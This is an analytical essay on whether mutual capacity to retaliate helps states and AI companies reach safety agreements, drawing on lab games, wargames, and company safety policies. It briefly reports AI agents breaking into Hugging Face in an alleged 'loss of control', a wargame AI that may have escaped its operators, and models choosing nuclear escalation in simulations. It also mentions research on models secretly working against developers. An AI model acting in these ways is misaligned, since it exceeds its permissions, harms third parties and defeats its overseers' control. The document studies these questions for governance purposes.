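In 1962, Deutsch and Krauss published further experiments in which players could talk over an intercom. When talking was optional, most pairs said little and did no better. When players had to talk on every trip, pairs with one gate improved but pairs with two did not. In a later experiment, Deutsch and Krauss coached players to propose terms fair to both sides, and this helped. A communication channel between two governments may likewise achieve little if they have nothing specific to propose.

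### Gates, warnings and real money

Other psychologists soon questioned whether the game had much to do with threats. Closing a gate blocks the road as well as giving a warning, so the losses of players with gates might have come only from obstruction. In 1966, Jerry Shomer, Alice Davis and Harold Kelley published a version in which players could signal a threat without doing harm. In their experiments, the ability to threaten did not have the damaging effect that Deutsch and Krauss had found, and players could use the signals to coordinate.

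The original study's use of imaginary money was another weakness. Philip Gallo found in 1966 that players competing for real money cooperated much more than those who had nothing at stake. Some of the women in the original study may have cared more about beating the other player than about losses they would never have to pay. Lowell Borah also found no significant difference between pairs with and without threats in a similar 1963 experiment.

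So the original result holds best for harm that takes little effort and can be inflicted on impulse. Some sabotage of AI projects, such as quietly corrupting a rival's training data, would fit that description. A public warning about a particular data center is closer to the signals in the 1966 experiments, because the rival has a chance to respond before anyone is hurt. This lends some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' advice that governments should discuss in advance which projects they would disable.

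The game is weak evidence of how much governments would lose, because they have staff whose job is to think before retaliating and would probably change course before repeating the same mistake 20 times. The trucking firms also had no peaceful standoff that was better than a deal, so the experiment cannot test the claim that a standoff makes agreements unnecessary.

### Small and large capacities to punish

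Deutsch and Krauss compared people who could hurt each other with people who could not. For states that can already retaliate, the question is instead what happens when their means of retaliation become more powerful. Two theories make opposite predictions about this for parties of equal strength.

The sociologist Edward Lawler's bilateral deterrence theory predicts that two parties will punish each other less when each can do more damage to the other. Each fears retaliation more, and it is less worried about being attacked because it realizes that its opponent has the same fear. Conflict spiral theory predicts more punishment, because greater power is more tempting to use and makes the opponent look more dangerous. Each party then expects an attack and is quicker to strike.

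Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988), in *Coercive Capability in Conflict*, tested the two theories on people who bargained by explicit offers and could also punish each other. They varied how much damage each bargainer could do and observed how often the bargainers did it. Their results generally favored bilateral deterrence, because equal bargainers punished each other less when both could do more damage. Andrew Michener and Eugene Cohen had also reported evidence for deterrence in 1973, when they varied how heavily two opponents could punish each other.

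These findings can be reconciled with the trucking game. Suppose B could win a concession worth 3 by hurting A, and thinks there is an even chance that A will retaliate. If A can do only 2 units of harm, the expected harm to B is 1, so B goes ahead. If A can do 20 units, the expected harm is 10, so B holds back. Closing a gate in the trucking game did only a small amount of harm, as in the first case. A modest capacity to retaliate may therefore be the most dangerous kind, because each side is tempted to use its own and is not very afraid of the other's. This is a conjecture, since neither experiment covered the whole range from no power to great power. If it is right, two states that can only delay each other's AI projects by a few weeks may hurt each other more often than two states that can black out each other's cities.

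Bilateral deterrence theory also predicts that unequal strength leads to more punishment than equal strength does, because the stronger party has little to fear and the weaker one expects to be attacked. Conflict spiral theory predicts less, because the weaker party has little ability to fight back. Results from the trucking game are closer to the second prediction, since pairs with one gate lost less than pairs with two.

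Fear of retaliation also depends on whether the victim can still respond. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi let participants pay a small sum to inflict a larger loss on a partner, and whoever struck first left the other unable to strike. Attacking brought no profit, but participants still attacked more often when their partner could attack them than when the partner was harmless, so fear of being attacked was a motive. A secret way into a rival's data centers could create the same fear.

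Participants in these experiments knew exactly how much damage each side could do, but governments have to guess how much damage a rival's cyberweapons could do. Lawler and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to nuclear weapons and trade sanctions, whose effects governments know fairly well, than to new ways of sabotaging AI.

Punishing an opponent less is also different from making concessions. Two bargainers who are afraid to hurt each other may settle, or both may hold their positions and wait. The results of Lawler and colleagues support the claim that strong states can restrain each other in a standoff, but we cannot infer from them whether those states would then accept inspections or limits.

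### When the punished can strike back

Once an agreement exists, someone has to punish violations, and the violator may punish them in return. The economist Nikos Nikiforakis studied this in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008). Participants played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a common fund. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Contributing one token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off.

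If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. But if one member contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything, that member would end with 44 and the others with 24 each. Safety terms can create the same temptation to cheat.

Nikiforakis compared three versions of the game. In the first, members could only contribute. In the second, after contributing, they saw what each member had given and could pay to reduce someone's earnings. Earlier experiments had shown that such punishment can sustain high contributions. The third version added a stage in which punished members learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people in return.

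The extra stage removed most of the benefits of punishment. Members who had contributed became less willing to punish those who had not, and cooperation broke down. Groups earned less than in the basic version, where nobody could punish anyone and most people contributed little. Members retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Some seem to have done so out of anger and others to discourage punishment in later rounds.

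That rate probably understates the danger. People could choose not to punish violators they expected to retaliate, so the punishments Nikiforakis observed were likely the safer ones. A low rate of retaliation against real-world sanctions would be reassuring only if governments were also sanctioning the violators most likely to retaliate.

A numerical example shows how the prospect of retaliation can deter states from enforcing safety terms. Suppose four states sign a limit on AI research and one of them breaks it, so that each of the others loses 4. Any one of the three could end the violation by imposing sanctions, but would lose 2 by doing so. If the violator retaliates, the state that imposed the sanctions loses another 10. A state will therefore act alone only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 20 percent. At 25 percent, its expected loss from imposing sanctions is 4.5, which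 is more than the 4 it would save, so none of the three acts, even though ending the violation would save them 12 in total.

If the three impose the sanctions jointly and share the consequences equally, each loses 1.5 in expectation and gains 4, so enforcement now leaves all of them better off. But each would still prefer the other two to do it, so the agreement would probably have to require every member to take part and punish those that stayed out.

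Laurent Denant-Boemont, David Masclet and Charles Noussair tested something close to this in 2007. Participants could take revenge on those who punished them and could punish people who had failed to punish others, and they did both. Punishing non-punishers raised contributions, but revenge lowered them by more. With five rounds of unrestricted punishment, groups did worse than if nobody had contributed.

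These experiments are less directly relevant to a two-party agreement between the United States and China, because the victim of a violation cannot leave enforcement to anyone else and receives the whole benefit of restoring compliance. It may still hold back if it expects a damaging response. The players in the experiments also had equal means to punish, whereas a state with nuclear weapons or a near-monopoly on some vital material can make punishing it much more dangerous than punishing anyone else. Members of a larger agreement would have good reason to decide before signing what the penalties will be and which responses to them would count as new violations.

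Laboratory games also leave out the chance of winning permanently. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* includes it in a formal model of two rival states. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. It then chooses repeatedly, until AGI arrives, between complying with a restraint arrangement, racing openly and cheating in secret. The threat of punishment deters less when the rivals believe AGI is near, as in the earlier calculation in which superintelligence might arrive in any year.

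In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that cheats to reach AGI first can be stopped only if the cheating is detected. RAND recommends that states work out early how to tie what each receives after AGI to how it behaved beforehand. If the benefits were shared under such a rule, a cheater could still lose something after the race was over. The rule would be of little use against a cheater powerful enough to take whatever it wanted.

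### What players do in AI race exercises

Tabletop exercises, unlike any laboratory game, include an AI program that might change the balance of power. Players take the roles of governments or companies and decide how to respond as a scenario unfolds.

Intelligence Rising is one of the best-known simulation games. It typically has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported that the companies generally race each other, and that they tell governments they care about safety but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The developers, who drew on 43 games, also saw teams reach international agreements but struggle to maintain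 them.

Players in these games therefore wanted agreements, even though they could attack one another. But the attacks by governments that were losing fit the models in which a power shift gives the declining side a reason to strike.

MIRI's essay on the conditions for deterrence describes similar behavior in exercises, including one based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. MIRI calls the result stable because both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. The essay acknowledges that the sample is limited. Both states also choose sabotage in Root's model.

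If real governments behaved this way, failing to agree would lead to a race with sabotage rather than a standoff, which would favor an agreement. But a race that both sides find tolerable might last a long time, as the players' race did. The rules of an exercise also matter, because if its designers assume that sabotage only slows a project, players cannot discover that it would have stopped one.

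RAND has run exercises with people closer to government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI series, in which participants face an acute crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarizes six sessions held in 2025. The participants, who included RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials, played members of the US National Security Council's top committee.

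They learned that China had built an AI system, LING MAO, that could find and repair weaknesses in software. American spies were losing access to Chinese networks as the system repaired them. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffered disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence pointed to Beijing but was inconclusive. An AI system might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else might have been exploiting the confusion.

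Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use their remaining access before they lost it. Some suggested trying to steal the model. They favored these actions despite the risk of retaliation because they feared a lasting shift in power rather than a temporary setback. They also complained that they knew too little about how capable LING MAO was, or how close American developers were to building something similar.

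This is fairly good evidence that the pressure to use a means of sabotage before losing it can influence experienced people. It is weaker evidence about what a president would do. The participants were arguing for actions whose consequences they would not face, and in the scenario the country was already under attack. They also played only the American side, so there was no Chinese team to negotiate or make threats of its own.

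Exercises may also overstate aggression because, as League and Dawson (2026) note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, wargames give players a strong bias toward action that does not match reality. Players who have set aside a day for an exercise are unlikely to spend it waiting. Most exercises are also run too few times, and vary too much between sessions, to show what caused the players' decisions.

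RAND's game Breakwater is about the decision to attack a rival's AI industry. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) says the game is meant to explore when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down, how their beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the lessons from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses, which would need many more games to test.

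Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that he helped organize. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An exercise with only one side's team could not have revealed this misunderstanding. If restraint can look like a threat, mild sabotage could easily look like the start of something worse. This is a serious problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's idea that limited sabotage could show a rival where the red line is.

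Even if a crisis makes both sides more eager for an agreement, they may not have time to negotiate one. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that players needed international cooperation to manage AI models that crossed borders, but negotiations moved too slowly to help. Governments also depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. Agreeing in advance on whom to call and what information to provide would avoid some of the delay.

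### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also begun to run crisis games with language models as the players. They can repeat a game far more often with models than with human teams, and governments may come to use models as advisers. But a model playing a head of state does not risk losing a country, so its choices are at best indirect evidence about human leaders.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulations. Payne reported that threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides' threats were highly credible, conflict accelerated. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose to give way, even under severe pressure.

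If governments behaved like Payne's models, a mutual capacity to retaliate would lead to a conflict spiral and leave little room for agreement on safety terms. But League and Dawson got very different results in their own game. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, faced a militarized crisis over a disputed border, and the models playing them could set their own goals. The models made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance somewhat in its favor. The models again avoided war, and made no nuclear demonstrations.

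In the last version, League and Dawson instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals set in a game rather than from a tendency in the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead attribute escalation to training data that contains a great deal of writing about coercion and nuclear strategy and much less about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that their results cannot settle the matter. Unlike Payne's game, theirs let models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu.

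Bargaining theory gives some support to the suggestion about goals. A player who must settle a dispute entirely on its own terms treats every compromise as a failure. If its opponent will not accept those terms, no deal is possible unless a threat forces the opponent to surrender. By analogy, two governments that want to be safe from each other's AI could find terms that satisfy both, but a government determined to win the race has much less room to negotiate, however badly its rival could hurt it.

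*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how more than a hundred national security experts and, in separate simulations, language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were similar overall, but the models differed significantly from the experts in particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. Such models could therefore miss the effect of a leader's character, which may have mattered a great deal when Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

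## Agreements between AI developers

Unlike states, AI companies answer to courts and governments, which can enforce some safety terms and forbid others. The two best-known American developers have already made safety promises that depend on what their rivals do.

### What companies can do to one another

When one company releases a risky model, a rival can respond by releasing its own sooner than planned. The rival can also cut prices, although American law forbids selling below cost as part of a realistic plan to drive out competitors and then charge more. It can hire away the other company's researchers, because California, where many AI developers are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. It can also sue. In September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI and accused it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI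 denied.

A company can also stop selling to a rival, since American law generally lets a single company choose its customers. In August 2026, Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, a programming tool, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. On August 28, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end access on November 12, the latest date it could, and to provide no future models.

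The decision looks partly like punishment for past breaches and partly like protection against new ones. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it sells a competing tool called Codex. The market research firm IDC writes in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turns model access into "a competitive instrument". It adds that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, so the harm is limited. OpenAI has also lost some leverage, because SpaceX has one less reason to respect OpenAI's terms if it expects no new models for Cursor whatever it does.

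Companies can retaliate in this way and still cooperate on safety. In August 2025, Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* ("OpenAI and Anthropic conducted a mutual safety assessment of their AI models"). Later that month, the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. Each had relaxed some safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic reported worrying behavior in two OpenAI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. But they had done the testing earlier that summer, so the publication shows only that they were still willing to release the results after the dispute, not that they would have started the project then.

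### Courts, regulators and competition law

Companies that disagree about a breach can ask a court to decide who is right and award damages, whereas states have to judge for themselves. A company that loses can appeal, but it cannot lawfully punish the winner for enforcing the judgment. Counter-punishment, which ruined cooperation in Nikiforakis's experiment, is therefore less of a danger for companies than for states.

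Governments can also act when no competitor wants to. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rival might hesitate to bring a case like this for fear of a countersuit or losing access to OpenAI's models.

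Competition law makes it difficult for two companies to sign a contract to pause training that a court would enforce. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. A promise between competitors to delay their products could easily violate both, and courts do not enforce illegal contracts.

A good purpose may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike an AI pause, that agreement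 made the public less safe, but the fine shows that regulators object to agreements that hold back technology as well as to agreements on price.

Joint standards for safety tests carry less legal risk than agreements to limit the pace of development, because courts weigh the standards' benefits against any harm to competition. The law also allows any company to slow down alone and hope that others follow. Competition law therefore obstructs agreed limits on pace the most, and these are the terms a company has the least reason to adopt alone. Legislators could exempt such agreements, or make them unnecessary by imposing the same limit on everyone.

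The law and the capacity to retaliate can both hinder an agreement, as they did in a 2007 dispute between Apple and Palm, a maker of handheld devices. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, proposed that the two companies stop hiring each other's employees, and hinted that Apple might otherwise sue Palm over patents. Palm's chief executive, Edward Colligan, refused, saying that the proposal was probably illegal and that Palm had patents of its own. Apple and several other companies did make such agreements, until the US Justice Department stopped them in 2010. Palm's capacity to retaliate helped it resist a deal that would have hurt its employees.

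### Patents and the power to sue

Semiconductor companies have long used patents to protect themselves in this way. A chip contains so many inventions that its manufacturer can hardly avoid infringing someone's patent, and a court order to stop production could idle a very expensive factory. In "The Patent Paradox Revisited" (2001), Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied 95 American semiconductor companies from 1979 to 1995. Such companies had said in surveys that they did not rely heavily on patents to profit from their inventions, yet patents per dollar of research roughly doubled in about a decade, as American law became more favorable to patent owners. Hall and Ziedonis concluded from interviews and statistics that companies with costly factories were racing to build patent portfolios, which they could use to fend off lawsuits and bargain for access to other companies' inventions.

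Such companies often sign cross-licenses, in which each lets the other use its patents. Peter Grindley and David Teece described in 1997 how the company with the weaker portfolio may pay the other the difference. Nash's model would predict this. If a legal fight would cost A 5 and B 8, and a cross-license would prevent it, then under Nash's formula B pays A 1.5, and each ends up 6.5 better off than if they had fought.

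Later research supports the idea that patents deter lawsuits. In 2004, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman found that patents were much more likely to end up in court if their owners held few other patents. Owners with many patents to trade were better able to settle. Other differences between large and small owners, such as how often they deal with the same opponents, may explain part of this gap.

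Companies that own patents but make no products are another useful comparison, because nobody can countersue them for infringement. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Kominers found that these companies tend to sue businesses with plenty of cash. But the threat of a countersuit does not always prevent litigation. Apple and Samsung both had large patent portfolios and still fought over smartphone patents from 2011 to 2018.

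The patent evidence therefore supports the argument that mutual capacity to retaliate encourages agreement. But a cross-license removes limits on what each company may do with technology, whereas a safety agreement would add them. The closest equivalent to a cross-license in AI would be a promise not to sabotage each other's projects. Patents are also safer to rely on for retaliation than secret access to a rival's data centers, because a company that gets sued still has its own patents and can sue back, so neither side needs to sue first.

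Companies may also keep racing to acquire patent portfolios after they start signing licenses. Ziedonis found in 2004 that companies patented more aggressively when the patents they might need were spread among many owners, especially companies that had invested heavily in factories. A growing number of AI developers could likewise make each one more eager to collect bargaining chips and make a general settlement harder to reach.

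### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the companies' own rules for handling severe risks, both include provisions that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 update says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

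Anthropic used to promise safeguards whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, ended that promise. The policy argues that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". As a further reason for the change, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could force it to pause. The new policy has three commitments tied to competitors.

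| Provision | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: weaker safeguards elsewhere | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, within the limits above |
| Anthropic: in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model | Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
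| Anthropic: safe competitors | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Anthropic must match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic: a better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Anthropic's duty to delay when it is in the lead lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it has no firm duty to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, which may be when a delay matters most. The requirement that all competitors be safe is also hard to meet. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be 41 percent.

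METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its policy's threshold for dramatically faster AI research. If she is right, the commitments on dangerous models already apply, but they would not require a delay unless Anthropic had a clear lead or all its close competitors were demonstrably safe.

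A provision like OpenAI's could deter a rival from dropping its safeguards, or it could just permit OpenAI to drop its own. Which effect it has depends on whether the rival would regret the outcome. Suppose two companies each earn 10 while both keep their safeguards. A company that drops them saves 1 and, if its rival keeps them, also wins customers worth 3 from that rival. It then bears some of the harm from its accidents, through lawsuits and lost trust.

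| Harm the company bears | Payoff from dropping safeguards alone | Payoff to each if both drop them | Does the threat to match deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 10.5 | No, because the company still gains after its rival matches it |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | Yes, if the rival responds soon enough |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | There is no need, because dropping safeguards never pays |

In the first row, both companies end up better off without safeguards, and the public bears most of the harm. A right to match a rival then only lets a company drop its safeguards too. In the second row, the threat to match works if the rival needs less than a third of the total time to respond. The threat is also credible, because a company that was the only one to keep its safeguards would earn just 7. Courts and regulators can therefore make a conditional commitment much more effective by making companies pay for accidents.

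OpenAI's conditions make its provision safer for the public but weaker as a threat. OpenAI must confirm the facts before it responds and stay more cautious than its rival, so the rival may keep some of its advantage. Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors works more like a reward. A competitor that prefers mutual caution can invest in safety and show the results, which could oblige Anthropic to be just as careful.

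The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the same commitments but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in circumstances beyond these three cases. That intention may be sincere, but a competitor deciding whether to take a risk of its own could hardly count on it.

### Pledges to slow down and admit evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators even if its rivals did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to match that commitment.

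Neither man publicly threatened the other, but both companies were under pressure. OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei wrote after researchers had left Anthropic and warned about the technology, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Employees of AI companies had also been signing a public statement on slowing down, which had 1,134 signatures by July 28, according to a copy akrolsmir posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At the end of September, the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise of outside auditors.

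Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak with staff. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

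OpenAI's program had a difficult start. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them.

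The terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

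Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but says it does not provide the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. That criticism seems fair, but the program is still a real step beyond the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Researchers spent six days at OpenAI for that investigation, while Apollo is due to work there for four months.

There is less sign of progress on the pace of development. METR found that Anthropic's development had sped up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Most of the period METR reviewed came before Amodei's essay, so the finding does not show that Anthropic broke a promise. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before them. Anthropic removed many details from the published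 report, which McCandlish defended partly by saying they could help competitors go faster. Rivalry can therefore limit what a company discloses even when it has invited the reviewers in.

Companies can match each other's safety measures without threatening each other, at least when the measures are modest and the public is watching. But they could hardly enforce a promise to give assessors access by retaliating in kind. If Anthropic thought OpenAI was giving its assessors too little access, it could restrict its own evaluators, but that would damage Anthropic's reputation and leave OpenAI no worse off. Journalists, employees and governments have to apply the pressure instead. If the companies promised to slow down, each could punish a breach by speeding up again. But that promise would require each company to give up much more, and competition law could forbid them from making it to each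 other.

### A cartel of states and companies

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments and companies could set standards together. They think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses overlap too closely for a state to admit inspectors safely. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn little about a country's conventional forces.

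Vaynman and Volpe want to make military uses of AI easier to recognize, rather than limit AI as such. Developers could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware or keep them on separate networks. Long-range missiles and space rockets offer a precedent for making technologies easier to tell apart. The United States and the Soviet Union deployed the two in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground.

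Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one country could impose such standards, since even American limits on chip exports have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. An agreement between two governments would leave out other countries and the companies that do most AI development. They therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards, audit its members and deny advanced military AI to countries that refused to comply. They compare it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and kept sensitive technology from India until 2008.

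Companies might join an agreement on standards for three reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified products, such as wood from well-managed forests. Companies may also fear exclusion, as American chemical manufacturers did when they faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also make compliance cheaper. Customs officers, for example, help keep diamonds that finance wars out of legal trade. AI companies have similar motives, since governments are large customers and could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the standards.

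Unlike mutual retaliation, the threat of exclusion runs mainly in one direction. A company that loses military contracts can sue or lobby, but it usually cannot do equal harm to the government, which makes the threat easier to carry out. Government involvement could also reduce the legal risk that a cartel of companies would otherwise face under competition law. The states in the cartel would still have the usual problems enforcing the agreement among themselves.

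Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan depends on no state being able to gain a large advantage by reaching AGI first, any secret lead being short, and the rules not forcing companies to reveal information that endangers their wider position. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how much automated research could speed up progress, the first two conditions would fail. A watermark identifies only the systems that carry it, so a state could cheat by using an unmarked civilian model for military work, and inspectors would have to look inside its military systems to find out. Even perfect labels on military AI would not restrict a company that automated its research for commercial reasons.
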